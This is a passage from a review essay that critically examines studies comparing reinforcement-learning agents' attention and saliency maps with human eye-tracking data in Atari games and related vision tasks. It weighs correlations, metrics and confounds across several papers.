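In an invented example, an agent's map becomes more human-like up to the fifth checkpoint and then stops changing (0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4), while its score starts to rise only after the fifth checkpoint (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5). The two never rise at the same time, but their correlation is 0.59, not far below the KL figures for Breakout and Frostbite.

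*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that agents learning Breakout quickly shifted their attention from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle, before their scores improved noticeably. The same pattern appeared in Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. An agent may have to pick out the ball before it can learn to hit it, in which case the shift in attention would be a cause of the later improvement. But a correlation over ten checkpoints would look much the same whether or not the shift caused the improvement.

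The 2020 version reports even higher correlations, 0.986 for CC and 0.975 for KL, and concludes that small changes in similarity reliably predict changes in performance. The difference seems to come mostly from the order of the calculation. In 2020, the team averaged across games first and then correlated the two resulting smooth curves, whereas the final paper calculates a correlation for each game and then averages them. Averaging the games first removes their individual ups and downs, which a prediction about a particular agent would have to get right.

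The controls rule out the simplest version of the objection, that training would make the agents' maps resemble any reference map. Similarity to the Itti-Koch map mostly fell as scores rose. Similarity to the motion map had almost no relation to the score in Frostbite and Seaquest, at least on CC. So training moved the agents' maps specifically towards the places people look. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that image features drive attention at first and reward then reshapes it, which seems right, if incomplete.

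According to the appendix, the agents' maps also became more similar to the human maps in Montezuma's Revenge, and the agents learned to attend to the enemy at the bottom of the screen, although they never scored. It's not clear why. Similarity rose without any improvement in performance in the one game that the correlation has to leave out.

A better test would compare agents trained for the same length of time to see whether those with more human-like maps play better. Guo and colleagues had five such agents for every condition, but they averaged the five maps. The maps were so alike that the differences between the agents may have been too small to explain anything.

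### Repeating the analysis with real gaze

All of these results use predicted gaze. As a check, Guo and colleagues also ran the agents on frames from people's own games in the final paper and compared the agents' maps with the fixations that the eye tracker recorded.

For this comparison they added another score, recall, which is the fraction of human fixations that land on pixels the agent attends to. A pixel counts as attended if the agent's map gives it more than an equal share of the attention, which is 1/7,056 on a frame of 84 by 84 pixels. Attention to other pixels doesn't lower recall, so recall fits better than KL with the idea that extra attention isn't a fault.

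| Game | Recall and score | KL and score |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.58 (p = 0.08) | 0.64 (p = 0.04) |
| Freeway | 0.88 (p < 0.001) | 0.90 (p < 0.001) |
| Frostbite | −0.46 (p = 0.17) | 0.34 (p = 0.32) |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.68 (p = 0.03) | 0.82 (p = 0.003) |
| Seaquest | 0.84 (p = 0.002) | 0.70 (p = 0.026) |

Guo and colleagues conclude that using human data does not affect their main conclusions. That is fair for Freeway, Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, but not for Frostbite, where the correlation is no longer significant on either score and has the wrong sign on recall. The average correlation across the five games is 0.50 for recall and 0.68 for KL, down from about 0.8 with predicted gaze.

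One possible reason is that real fixations are noisier than the smooth output of a gaze model, which would weaken any correlation. Another is that the agents trained on different frames from the ones people saw. People get much further in Frostbite than these agents, so many of the human frames probably show situations that the agents never trained on.

### The discount factor

The agents so far all used the default discount factor γ of 0.99. Guo and colleagues also trained agents with γ at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9999. Each value corresponds roughly to a planning horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 2 steps for 0.5, 10 for 0.9, 100 for 0.99 and 10,000 for 0.9999.

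Averaged over the games, the agents' maps were most similar to human maps when γ was about 0.9. The individual games vary a lot:

| Game | γ with the most human-like map |
|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.9 |
| Freeway | 0.9 and 0.99 |
| Frostbite | 0.7 on CC, 0.5 on KL |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.9 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.99 |
| Seaquest | 0.5 |

The maps show fairly clearly that agents with a low γ depended on very few objects. As γ rose, they depended on more, including objects that only matter later in the game. When γ was above 0.9, the Breakout agents attended to the lives and the score at the top of the screen, the Seaquest agents attended to the oxygen bar, and the Ms. Pac-Man agents attended to objects besides Ms. Pac-Man.

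The human map for a frame typically covers one to three objects, so the best match will be an agent that also depends on one to three objects, whatever its reasons. The match therefore doesn't show that people plan about ten steps ahead. Seaquest players do care about their oxygen, and in one example from the 2020 version, the human map highlights the oxygen bar along with an approaching enemy. But players can usually rely on memory for the oxygen level, which probably explains some of the drop in similarity above 0.9.

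These results also avoid the problem with the checkpoints, since similarity and score no longer share an upward trend. In most games, the agents scored best with γ at the default of 0.99, even though their maps were more human-like at 0.9 or below. The exceptions were Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man, where agents with γ at 0.9 scored higher than the default agents. In Ms. Pac-Man, the map was also most human-like at 0.9. In Seaquest, the best-scoring agents had γ at 0.9, but the most human-like map came from agents with γ at 0.5.

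Guo and colleagues suggest that being slightly short-sighted helps an agent focus on the most urgent targets. They cite the agents trained with a discount factor of 0.9999, which played badly even though their training had converged after 200 million samples. This is plausible, but the agents' poor play could also have a more ordinary cause. The further ahead an agent counts rewards, the noisier its estimates of future reward, and noisy estimates make learning harder regardless of what the agent attends to. The maps would probably look scattered under either explanation.

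### Bad perception or bad policy

When an agent loses a life, it may have failed to detect the danger, or it may have detected the danger and still made the wrong move. These failures need different fixes, but the score alone doesn't show which one occurred. Guo and colleagues tried to tell them apart by using the human map as a guide to what the agent should have attended to.

For each game except Freeway, where the agent rarely makes mistakes, the researchers collected 100 frames from just before the agent lost a life. They then compared how closely the agent's map matched the human's on these failure frames and on the standard frames. They call a failure "bad perception" if the agent's map was less human-like than usual just before it. If the map was at least as human-like as usual, the agent had the right information but acted wrongly on it, which they call "bad policy".

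In one Breakout frame, the human map highlights the ball but the agent's map doesn't, and the agent misses it. In another, both maps highlight the ball and it is still within the agent's reach, but the agent misses it.

Over all 100 frames, the games fall into two groups. In Montezuma's Revenge, similarity dropped significantly in the failure frames. In one of these frames, the human map highlights an approaching enemy, while the agent's map highlights the bottom of a ladder. According to the appendix, Frostbite belongs to the same group. In an example from that game, the agent attends to the igloo's entrance while an enemy closes in on the player's character.

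Similarity went up in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest. The Ms. Pac-Man agent attended to Ms. Pac-Man and the nearest ghost, as human players did, but still ran into the ghost. The Seaquest agent attended to the empty oxygen bar but didn't refill its oxygen. Guo and colleagues conclude that Montezuma's Revenge is perceptually harder for agents than Ms. Pac-Man.

Later papers tend to leave out this difference between games. In *Revealing Human Attention Patterns from Gameplay Analysis for Reinforcement Learning* (2025, also titled *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning*), Krauss and Yairi summarize the finding as agents failing more often when their attention diverges from human gaze. This is true of Montezuma's Revenge and Frostbite, but Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest show the opposite.

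### Does the diagnosis hold up?

There are several reasons to doubt this, and the first comes from Ms. Pac-Man. Just before the player loses a life, there is always a ghost right next to Ms. Pac-Man. A person looks at the ghost, and the agent's choice of action is also likely to depend heavily on it, since the ghost matters much more than a dot on the other side of the maze. The human and agent maps both concentrate around the ghost, so their similarity rises because the frame is dangerous.

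The KL score makes this effect larger. Suppose an agent normally has 60% of its map in places where people don't look and keeps the human proportions elsewhere. Its KL is −ln(1 − 0.6) = 0.92. If danger cuts the 60% to 40%, its KL improves to 0.51, although the agent is no better at noticing what people notice. The obvious control would be a set of equally dangerous frames that the agent survived. If similarity is just as high in those, high similarity does little to explain why the agent died.

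Another problem is that the method examines the frame just before a death, which often comes after the mistake. Suppose an agent turns into a dead end because its output didn't depend on a distant ghost. That is a failure of perception, but a second later the ghost is right in front of the agent and the maps agree, so the method attributes the death to bad policy.

A bright spot on the ghost means only that blurring the ghost changes the network's output. Ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man are sometimes dangerous and sometimes edible, and the bright spot doesn't show which the network represents the ghost as. An agent that confused the two, which most people would call a perceptual error, would have a bright spot on the ghost in both cases.

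The problem is different in Montezuma's Revenge, where the low similarity may be due more to the lack of reward than to how hard the game is to perceive. When a player loses a life in an Atari game, they normally lose only the chance to score more points with it. The Montezuma agents never scored any points, so losing a life didn't reduce their reward. They had no reason to learn to watch for enemies, however easy the enemies were to see.

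The failure frames are probably not very varied either. A player needs a key to leave the first room, and picking up the key scores points, so all 100 deaths presumably happened in the same room.

The human map is least certain in failure frames. The two games in the main contrast also have the most and least accurate gaze models of the six, so differences in model accuracy could explain some of the contrast.

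The distinction between bad perception and bad policy is still useful. The Breakout frames show that it can help diagnose a single failure when someone checks the frame by eye, but it is much less reliable for judging an agent's play across a whole game.

### Frames the agents had never reached

Guo and colleagues also tested agents on parts of the games that were new to them. They again left out Freeway, and for each of the other games they took 100 frames from the human recordings, all from when the player's score was above the agent's best. The thresholds were 350 points in Breakout, 320 in Frostbite, 3,000 in Ms. Pac-Man, 1,800 in Seaquest and zero in Montezuma's Revenge.

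These frames are less advanced than they may sound. Lorenz and colleagues list a score of 64,710 for the Atari-HEAD players in 15 minutes of Seaquest, so a score of 1,800 is still near the start of a good human game. In Montezuma's Revenge, "late" means everything after the player first scores.

The similarity between agent and human maps dropped sharply in Frostbite and Montezuma's Revenge. Both games introduce new objects as the player advances. In a Frostbite frame, the human map highlights a polar bear that the agent had never encountered. In a Montezuma's Revenge frame, the human map highlights a fire beacon, while the agent's map highlights a skull that the agent had encountered earlier in the game.

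In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, similarity rose again. Later stages of these games contain the same objects, but there are more of them and they move faster. Guo and colleagues point out that this would explain why similarity didn't fall, but not why it rose. They suspect it rose because late-game frames, like the failure frames, are often dangerous. If they're right, danger alone can raise similarity, and the "bad policy" diagnosis for these two games looks even weaker.

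In Breakout, CC fell significantly and KL hardly changed. Guo and colleagues think KL held steady because the agent was still attending to the ball and the paddle, and CC fell because the remaining bricks were in an unfamiliar arrangement. This explanation fits how the two scores work, though the researchers say controlled experiments are needed to confirm it.

The human maps should be more accurate here than in the failure frames, because these frames come from games that people played. The drop with new objects is therefore one of the more convincing results in the paper. It's also not very surprising, because people can guess from experience that a fire is dangerous the first time they see one in a game. An agent that learns only from reward can't know that until it has touched the fire, and perhaps not even then if touching it loses no points. Guo and colleagues call this a "perception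 challenge", but an agent could detect the fire and still have no reason to act differently.

### Other algorithms

These results are all for PPO. To see whether similarity and score are also linked for other algorithms, Guo and colleagues downloaded agents that other groups had trained with four reinforcement learning algorithms (DQN, A2C, C51 and Rainbow) and two evolutionary methods, which make random changes to a network and keep the ones that work. Each algorithm had three to five trained agents, and the appendix reports correlations over 24 agents per game.

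Better agents again tended to have more human-like maps. The correlation between game score and CC averaged 0.631 over five games, excluding Montezuma's Revenge because most of the algorithms score zero on it. The correlation was 0.927 for Ms. Pac-Man, 0.743 for Freeway, 0.634 for Breakout, 0.553 for Seaquest and 0.298 for Frostbite. The Frostbite correlation was not significant (p = 0.158).

This check is more convincing than the one with checkpoints in one respect, because the 24 agents are not stages in the same training runs. But agents trained with the same algorithm tend to have similar maps and scores, so the number of independent cases is closer to the number of algorithms than to 24. With six cases, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 to be significant, and only Ms. Pac-Man's does.

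How much an agent has learned may also affect both its score and its similarity to human gaze, as it did with the checkpoints. An agent that has learned very little will have a low score and a map close to an untrained network's, and untrained PPO agents had an average CC of only 0.170. Including weak agents could produce a positive correlation even if similarity to human gaze made no difference to the scores of good agents.

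Algorithms such as DQN estimate future reward directly, and their maps often highlight the score display. Guo and colleagues cropped the score out of the comparison to be fair to these algorithms. This step is common in the field, but it favours these algorithms over others and removes one of the clearest differences between agents and people before measurement begins.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* provides useful contrasting evidence, although it doesn't involve human gaze. It compared ten agents for each of four algorithms and added up the saliency on each object in the game. Its main saliency method traces the output back through the network's layers and divides it among the input pixels. In Breakout, PPO, A2C and QR-DQN (a relative of DQN) all ended with scores of around 400, but PPO and A2C had about 20% of their attention on the bricks,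 compared with about 60% for QR-DQN.

The algorithms also had clearly different attention profiles in Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, even when their scores were equal. The main results held with three other saliency methods. In Breakout, changing the colour of the bricks ruined the play of the DQN and QR-DQN agents but barely affected the other two, so the difference in their saliency maps reflected a real difference between the agents.

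People playing Breakout mostly look at the ball and the paddle. The PPO agents would therefore probably match human gaze more closely than the QR-DQN agents, despite having about the same score. Among agents that already play well, how human-like a map is may depend more on the algorithm than on skill.

### The authors' caveats and later evidence

Guo and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They describe saliency maps as a way to explore an agent and form hypotheses, which researchers must then test by changing the state of the game and watching what the agent does. They think human gaze helps researchers decide which frames to test. They suggest that players' own goals, which the game's score doesn't capture, could explain some of the remaining gap between agents and people, as could memory and covert attention. They say they lacked the resources to repeat the learning and discount experiments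 with other algorithms.

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the whole study as of late 2026. The closest is Krauss and Yairi's work, which tests two of the study's claims with different agents, a different method and a partly different set of games (Freeway, Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest, Enduro, Space Invaders and Riverraid).

The study trained one network to hide most of each frame and a second to predict the player's next action from what was left. If the prediction stays accurate, the visible part must contain most of what the player's decision depended on, or at least something correlated with it. The study did this separately for the human players in Atari-HEAD and for agents trained with a variant of DQN.

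Hiding the same share of the frame hurt predictions of agents' actions about twice as much as predictions of people's actions. Krauss and Yairi read this as support for the finding that people rely on fewer regions, though the uncertainty is large and the results vary by game. In Ms. Pac-Man, predicting actions well took about 11% of the features for the agent and under 7% for the human players, but in Enduro it took 6.5% for the agent and 7.8% for people.

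They also compared both sets of maps with a gaze map that combines about three seconds of looking. On their scale, a random map would score 1, the human maps averaged 3.26 and the agents' maps averaged 2.49. So the agents' maps again matched human gaze better than chance, this time with a different algorithm and without blurring. But a random map is an easy baseline to beat because it doesn't account for the centre bias.

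Krauss and Yairi think the difference in breadth may be smaller than gaze studies suggest, because gaze shows only the peak of a player's attention. Their own set-up probably also makes the difference look smaller, because they removed the score and other interface elements from the screen before training. These elements drew the attention of Guo and colleagues' agents when the discount factor was high.

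## Agents built to select where they look

The agents in those comparisons all received the whole frame, so none of them had to select part of it. Other researchers build selection into the agent, either with an attention layer or by showing it only part of the screen at a time. People have to look selectively because they see sharply only near the center of their gaze, so an agent under a similar restriction might pick out the same things. The evidence for this is weaker than some of these researchers suggest.

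### Attention weights and mouse clicks

An early comparison comes from Mousavi, Schukat and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to predict where to look in interactive environments*. They added an attention layer to a DQN. The network's convolutional layers reduce the screen to a grid of 7 by 7 cells and describe each cell with 64 numbers. The attention layer then gives each cell a weight, based on what the cell contains and on the network's memory of earlier frames. The weights are positive and sum to one. The rest of the network receives only the weighted sum, where C_i is the description of cell i and α_i is its weight:

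c = Σ α_i C_i

If the cell with the ball has a weight of 0.9, c mostly describes the ball, and the other 48 cells together contribute little.

The human data in this comparison came from clicks, not an eye tracker. Three non-experts first played five Atari games to get used to them. They then watched recordings of the agent's games at five frames a second and clicked where they thought a player should look. The clicks are therefore opinions about where to look, formed with plenty of time and without having to control the game.

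The table compares the attention layer with two bottom-up models, Itti-Koch and GBVS (Graph-Based Visual Saliency). Each entry gives the NSS (chance is 0), then the AUC (chance is 0.5).

| Game | Attention layer | GBVS | Itti-Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.33 / 0.79 | −0.07 / 0.49 | −0.11 / 0.45 |
| Pong | 0.85 / 0.76 | 0.18 / 0.48 | 0.13 / 0.47 |
| Enduro | 0.70 / 0.69 | −0.08 / 0.58 | −0.05 / 0.59 |
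| Seaquest | 0.57 / 0.69 | 0.06 / 0.56 | 0.02 / 0.54 |
| Phoenix | 0.19 / 0.53 | −0.14 / 0.49 | 0.27 / 0.60 |

Mousavi and colleagues write that their model did significantly better than both others in all five games. Their own numbers contradict this for Phoenix, where Itti-Koch won on both scores. (They do say that Phoenix and Seaquest needed more than the two million training steps they used.)

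The attention layer clearly outperformed the bottom-up models in the other four games, but those models are easy to beat because they generally predict players' gaze badly. Mousavi and colleagues didn't score an ordinary DQN's saliency map against the same clicks, so we can't tell whether the attention layer made the agent any more human-like.

### An attention layer scored against recorded gaze

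In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) used real human gaze data from an early release of Atari-HEAD with 44 hours of play. The "free lunch" is a map of the agent's attention, obtained without lowering the agent's game score.

The attention layer sits between the last convolutional layer and the fully connected layers that choose the action. It produces one positive weight for each cell of the grid, and the network multiplies the cell's features by that weight. In the main version, Sparse FLS, the network doesn't add the cells together afterwards, so their positions are preserved for the later layers. The weights don't have to sum to one.

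Each cell responds to a particular square of the screen, its receptive field. To turn the weights into a map, Nikulin and colleagues shade each cell's square in proportion to the cell's weight and add up the shading. With the standard DQN layers, which Sparse FLS uses, each square is 36 pixels wide and covers about 18% of the area of an 84 by 84 frame. The map would therefore show a bright patch that large even if the network put all its weight on one cell.

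They also built Dense FLS, whose cells have much smaller receptive fields and give sharper maps. It has so many cells that it fits in memory only if the network sums them after weighting, which discards their positions.

For each design and game, they trained five agents with different random seeds, using PPO for 50 million steps, and tested each agent 8,192 times. The table gives mean scores and standard deviations.

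| Game | Baseline without attention | Sparse FLS | Dense FLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 6,949 ± 2,569 | 6,634 ± 2,361 | 866 ± 415 |
| Breakout | 618 ± 209 | 624 ± 211 | 532 ± 173 |
| Enduro | 3,808 ± 1,670 | 5,094 ± 1,876 | 2,114 ± 2,164 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,874 ± 1,701 | 5,421 ± 1,517 | 4,977 ± 1,253 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 ± 37 | 2,440 ± 382 | 1,368 ± 517 |
| Space Invaders | 3,867 ± 3,627 | 9,359 ± 13,230 | 1,549 ± 831 |

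Sparse FLS therefore provides saliency maps without lowering the agent's performance. Dense FLS did worse than the baseline in every game except Ms. Pac-Man, probably partly because it loses information about position. Sparse FLS also got worse in all six games when the researchers made it sum its cells.

### Is it "a close match to human attention"?

Nikulin and colleagues say in their introduction that the maps provide "a close match to human attention". They tested this by running the agents on frames from people's games. Each network input covers eight original frames, so they pooled the fixations from all eight. They left out BeamRider because it isn't in Atari-HEAD.

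| Game | Sparse NSS | Sparse KL | Sparse shuffled AUC | Dense NSS | Dense KL | Dense shuffled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.51 | 3.47 | 0.53 | 1.39 | 3.07 | 0.70 |
| Enduro | 1.59 | 3.18 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 3.45 | 0.58 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.63 | 3.49 | 0.52 | −0.14 | 4.08 | 0.61 |
| Seaquest | 0.56 | 3.49 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 3.55 | 0.69 |
| Space Invaders | 1.66 | 3.15 | 0.66 | −0.23 | 4.19 | 0.42 |

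These numbers don't show a close match. A map that uses no information about the particular frame has a shuffled AUC of about 0.5. Sparse FLS is within 0.03 of that in three games and below it in Seaquest.

The scores can mislead, as in Enduro, where Sparse FLS has an excellent-looking NSS of 1.59 but a shuffled AUC of only 0.53. Enduro is a racing game, and players presumably watch much the same stretch of road most of the time. A map that is always bright there will get a high NSS without picking out anything in the current frame. But shuffled AUC is a harsh test for such a game, because if people's gaze hardly moves, even another person's gaze would score not much above 0.5. Nikulin and colleagues don't give a human ceiling.

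The KL values are hard to judge without a reference point, but a rough one is possible. The human maps have 160 by 210 pixels and a blur of 5 pixels. If the maps sum to one and the person looked at a single spot, a completely uniform map would score

ln(33,600) − ln(2πe × 5²) ≈ 4.4

If the person's gaze were split evenly between two distant spots, it would score about 3.7. Sparse FLS, at 3.1 to 3.5, does only a little better than a blank map. Dense FLS is close to a blank map in Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders.

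The claim in the results section is more cautious than the one in the introduction: all the models beat random, but none is a clear winner. Even this is too strong, since Dense FLS has a negative NSS in two games and so did not beat random there.

Nikulin and colleagues also tested two older attention designs, which had somewhat better average shuffled AUCs (0.61 and 0.63, against 0.54 for Sparse FLS). Both make the attention weights sum to a fixed total, so more weight for one place means less for another. Sparse FLS has no such limit and can let the whole screen through. The higher scores might be a hint that a fixed total makes attention more human-like, but the designs differ in other ways too.

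The natural check would be Sparse FLS with its weights forced to sum to one. The researchers trained that version but left it out of their table of gaze scores. Its mean game score was lower in five of the six games, sometimes only slightly.

The agents' attention looks more human in individual frames than in the averages. As the oxygen in Seaquest ran low, a Dense FLS agent's attention concentrated around the oxygen bar, and the submarine rose to refill. A Sparse FLS agent attended to a target when a few of its pixels appeared at the left edge of the screen, but it ignored targets near the top.

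### Queries that come from memory

The weights in these attention layers depend at least partly on the current frame. The agent in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) selects what to look for before it processes the frame, which is closer to top-down attention in people.

The agent's vision network turns the frame into a grid of 27 by 20 cells. Each cell has a key, which describes it for matching, and a value, which holds the content to pass on. Meanwhile, the agent's memory network produces four queries from its state at the previous step. The agent compares a query q with the key K_i of every cell and turns the results into weights:

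A_i = exp(q · K_i) / Σ_j exp(q · K_j)

It then uses those weights to add up the values:

a = Σ A_i V_i

The exponential makes the selection sharp. If one cell matches the query with a score of 10 and the other 539 cells score 0, that cell gets about 98% of the weight. The memory network receives only the four sums, the queries, and the last action and reward. Summing discards position, so Mott and colleagues attach a fixed location code to every cell. A query can therefore match a kind of object, such as a ghost, or a place, such as the area just ahead of the player's car.

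In most games, the queries picked out the player's character, enemies, power-ups and the score. People also look at enemies, but the Atari-HEAD players rarely looked at their own characters.

In Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, the attention also ran along the paths the character could take next, and the agent took another route when a ghost was ahead. In Breakout and Space Invaders, the agent set up what Mott and colleagues call "trip wires". It kept some attention on a spot where nothing was happening yet and moved its paddle or ship when the ball or a bullet crossed that spot.

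Perturbation saliency would mostly miss a trip wire, an empty place the agent attends to, because blurring an empty background changes nothing. Attention weights can mark such a place, and people also look at empty places when they expect a ball to arrive there. Mott and colleagues didn't compare their agent with human gaze, so the resemblance to human anticipation is a judgment made from watching the videos.

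To test whether the queries mattered, they trained two altered agents whose attention depended only on the vision network, with no queries from memory. On a scale where 100% is a human score, the median over seven games fell from 541% to about 275% for both. Scores fell in six of the games but rose a lot in Seaquest, which they attributed to its enemies arriving in a fixed pattern.

The selection was also fairly strict. When they set every weight below a tenth of the maximum to zero, the agent's scores in four games didn't suffer. (Whether such weights explain a particular action is a harder question.)

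With the bottleneck, the agent's median score across 57 games was 407%, compared with 285% for the better of two networks without attention. Selecting where to look can therefore help an agent play, but the scores don't show that it selects what a person would.

### An agent that sees one patch at a time

All of these agents receive the whole frame before the attention layer operates. Shang and Ryoo (2023), in *Active Vision Reinforcement Learning under Limited Visual Observability*, trained agents that receive only a crop of the frame. At every step, the agent chooses a game action and where to place the crop.

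An agent like this has two things to learn at once, and each makes the other harder. If it looks in the wrong place, it can't learn which actions work, and if it acts badly, it can't learn which views are useful. Shang and Ryoo help it along with an extra reward. A separate network sees two successive views, o_t and o_{t+1}, and guesses which action a_t the agent took between them. The extra reward is

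r = −(1 − p(a_t | o_t, o_{t+1}))

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct action. The penalty is close to zero when the views make the action obvious and close to −1 when they don't. If the agent's own character is out of view, the action is hard to guess, so this reward favours keeping it in view. That probably pushes the agent away from human gaze, given how rarely players look at their own character.

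The method can work well, at least for robots. Shang and Ryoo let a simulated robot arm move its own camera. On the three harder tasks, such as opening a door, the best version of their agent beat agents that used any of the four camera views the researchers set up. But an agent with a camera fixed to the robot's hand did much better on the two easier tasks, lifting and stacking blocks.

CR-Eyes applies this approach to human gaze. Lorenz and colleagues use a DQN with one output for the game action and another for which of the 25 patches to look at next. The agent can also pause the game, as the Atari-HEAD players could. EMMA, an existing model of human eye movements, determines how long each shift of gaze takes. The agent loses reward for pausing and for large eye movements.

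The table shows its scores beside those of people and of a DQN that sees the whole screen.

| Game | Non-expert people | CR-Eyes, no pausing | CR-Eyes, pausing allowed | DQN, whole screen | Atari-HEAD players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 620 | 495 | 619 | 6,012 | 135,000 |
| Seaquest | 156 | 20 | 68 | 5,286 | 64,710 |
| H.E.R.O. | 6,087 | 5,112 | 8,649 | 19,950 | 77,185 |

Without pausing, CR-Eyes gets about 80% of the non-expert humans' score in Asterix, 84% in H.E.R.O. and 13% in Seaquest. Lorenz and colleagues describe its overall performance as comparable to the non-experts', which fits Asterix and H.E.R.O. but not Seaquest.

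CR-Eyes scored higher in all three games when it could pause, and the CR-Eyes paper says the agent used pauses to do better, as people do. But in H.E.R.O. the agent learned never to pause and still scored 69% more when pausing was allowed. Some other difference between the two settings, or luck in training, must account for that improvement. The agent's pauses in the other two games weren't much like people's either, since it mostly paused shortly before losing rather than in complex situations.

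### Similar maps from different eye movements

Lorenz and colleagues first compared where CR-Eyes and people looked over whole episodes of Seaquest. People looked mostly at the centre, while the agent looked mostly at the upper left, near where its submarine starts. Because the agent's episodes are much shorter, they then cut the human episodes to the same length, which made the two gaze maps much more alike. They base their claim that the agent's overall gaze pattern matches people's on this second comparison. They judge the match by eye and don't report a similarity score.

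Some of this similarity may come from the first few seconds of the game, when the submarine is always in roughly the same place and there isn't much else to look at.

The order in which the agent looked at things didn't match the human players' order at all. In one Asterix sequence, the character was in the top left corner while the agent kept looking at an empty area on the middle right. The agent also regularly missed enemies that were approaching. The paper is a little confusing here, since it says both that the agent identified its character as the relevant object and that the agent didn't focus on the character. The first statement seems to refer to the whole-episode maps and the second to the sequences.

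A map of a whole episode can hide a failure like this because it discards timing. In a hypothetical game, enemies appear equally often on the left and right. A person always looks at the side with the enemy, and an agent always looks at the other side. Their maps are identical because both spend half their time looking at each side, yet the agent never sees an enemy. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that saliency maps alone aren't enough to evaluate this kind of behaviour. Most other studies largely avoid this problem by using frame-by-frame maps, but they don't test the order of looks either.

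### Does a cost make an agent look like a person?

CR-Eyes has versions of two human limits, a small area of sharp vision and eye movements that take time. It therefore seems like a good test of whether these limits cause human-like gaze, but so far it hasn't settled the question.

The agent is designed to see only one patch at a time, so its narrow gaze is not a finding. It differed most from people in which patches it chose. Limiting an agent's vision is evidently not enough to make it look where people look.

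The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the penalties. Lorenz and colleagues tried different penalties for pausing and for large eye movements and kept the ones that best matched human data, so part of the agreement, such as how seldom the agent pauses, may result from that fitting. They don't report a version with no penalties. Shang and Ryoo don't penalize their agents for moving the view, but the two designs differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show what the penalties do. Isolating their effect would require training the same agent with several different penalties, including zero, and measuring how closely each version's gaze matches people's.

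CR-Eyes also lacks the peripheral vision that people have. People see blurrily outside the fovea, and movement there can prompt them to look. CR-Eyes gets no input from outside its patch, so it can't detect an enemy that appears elsewhere and has to choose where to look without that cue. Lorenz and colleagues suggest adding peripheral vision for this reason. Shang and Ryoo's released software can already supply a low-resolution view of the rest of the screen, so this wouldn't be hard to try.

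Knowledge of the game may matter more than any of this. People look where an enemy is about to be because they know how enemies move. Lorenz and colleagues think their agent lacks this knowledge because a DQN doesn't learn to predict what the game will do next. An agent that scores 20 points in Seaquest doesn't understand much about the game, so there is little reason to expect it to be better at choosing where to look than at playing.

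### Vision-language models

The newest gaze comparisons use vision-language models, which take in images and produce text, rather than game agents. The people in these studies looked at photographs.

Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, recorded where 49 people looked in 200 images. Some described the scene, and others said what a person in it was paying attention to. The researchers trained four small captioning models on the same two tasks and compared the models' attention weights with people's fixations. The choice of decoder, the part of the model that writes the caption, made the most difference. Models with an LSTM decoder (an older design with a running memory) reached 81 to 89% of the agreement between people, and those with a transformer decoder reached 47 to 74%.

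But the LSTM maps were almost uniform. They spread their weight over the equivalent of about 195 of the 196 image patches, compared with 18 to 26 for people, and they changed less between the two tasks than people's gaze did. They could still score well because the main measure was a rank correlation, which is unaffected by how faint a pattern is. The LSTM decoders also did better on five other measures, though four of those are unaffected by faintness too. A fixed map of where people look on average, mostly the centre, did better than all four models on the description task.

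A model's attention weights are different from its prediction of where people look. Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked two large models to point to the places they would examine in 4,887 photographs, either to find an object or to remember the scene. When the object was in the picture, the models' points correlated with the fixations of people doing the same search (average CC of 0.73 and 0.70). Maps built from the models' attention weights matched those fixations less well, even though Zhang chose the layers partly for their similarity to human gaze on pilot images. When the object was absent, the order of the models' points had almost nothing in common with the order of people's fixations.

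Wang and Vallejo (2026), in *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, also use predictions. They prompted GPT-4o to mark where attention would go in 33 scenes and found a broad match with the gaze of ten people. This shows that GPT-4o can roughly predict where people look, but not that its own processing depends on those places. Similarly, the clicks that Mousavi and colleagues collected from three people don't show where those people would have looked during a game.

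Studies comparing human gaze with the attention of vision-language models that play games are hard to find, if any exist. The closest work on models that take actions is probably *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026). It trains a robot's attention towards human gaze, so it can't show whether the two would have agreed without that training.

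## Human attention that eye tracking misses

The comparisons so far use gaze to measure what a player relies on. But a gaze map can leave out things the player remembers or sees in peripheral vision, and it can mark an empty spot because players sometimes look at a place before anything arrives there.

### Looking where the ball is about to be

Cricket batters are an extreme case because the ball can come at up to 160 km/h, leaving them less than 600 milliseconds to respond, and it bounces on the way. *Studies of Vision in Cricket* describes the first study of batters' eye and head movements, in which Land and McLeod recorded a professional, a successful amateur and an "incompetent amateur". The batters' gaze tended to jump ahead to where they expected the ball to bounce. *Are predictive saccades linked to the processing of peripheral information?* (Vater and Mann, 2022) reports that expert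 batters follow the ball for only the first 100 to 150 milliseconds, and that many batters make a second jump to where the bat will meet the ball. *The Head Tracks and Gaze Predicts* (Mann, Spratford and Abernethy, 2013) reports that two of the world's best batters could watch the ball as they hit it, which earlier researchers had thought impossible. The second jump helped by bringing their gaze to the right spot before the ball arrived.

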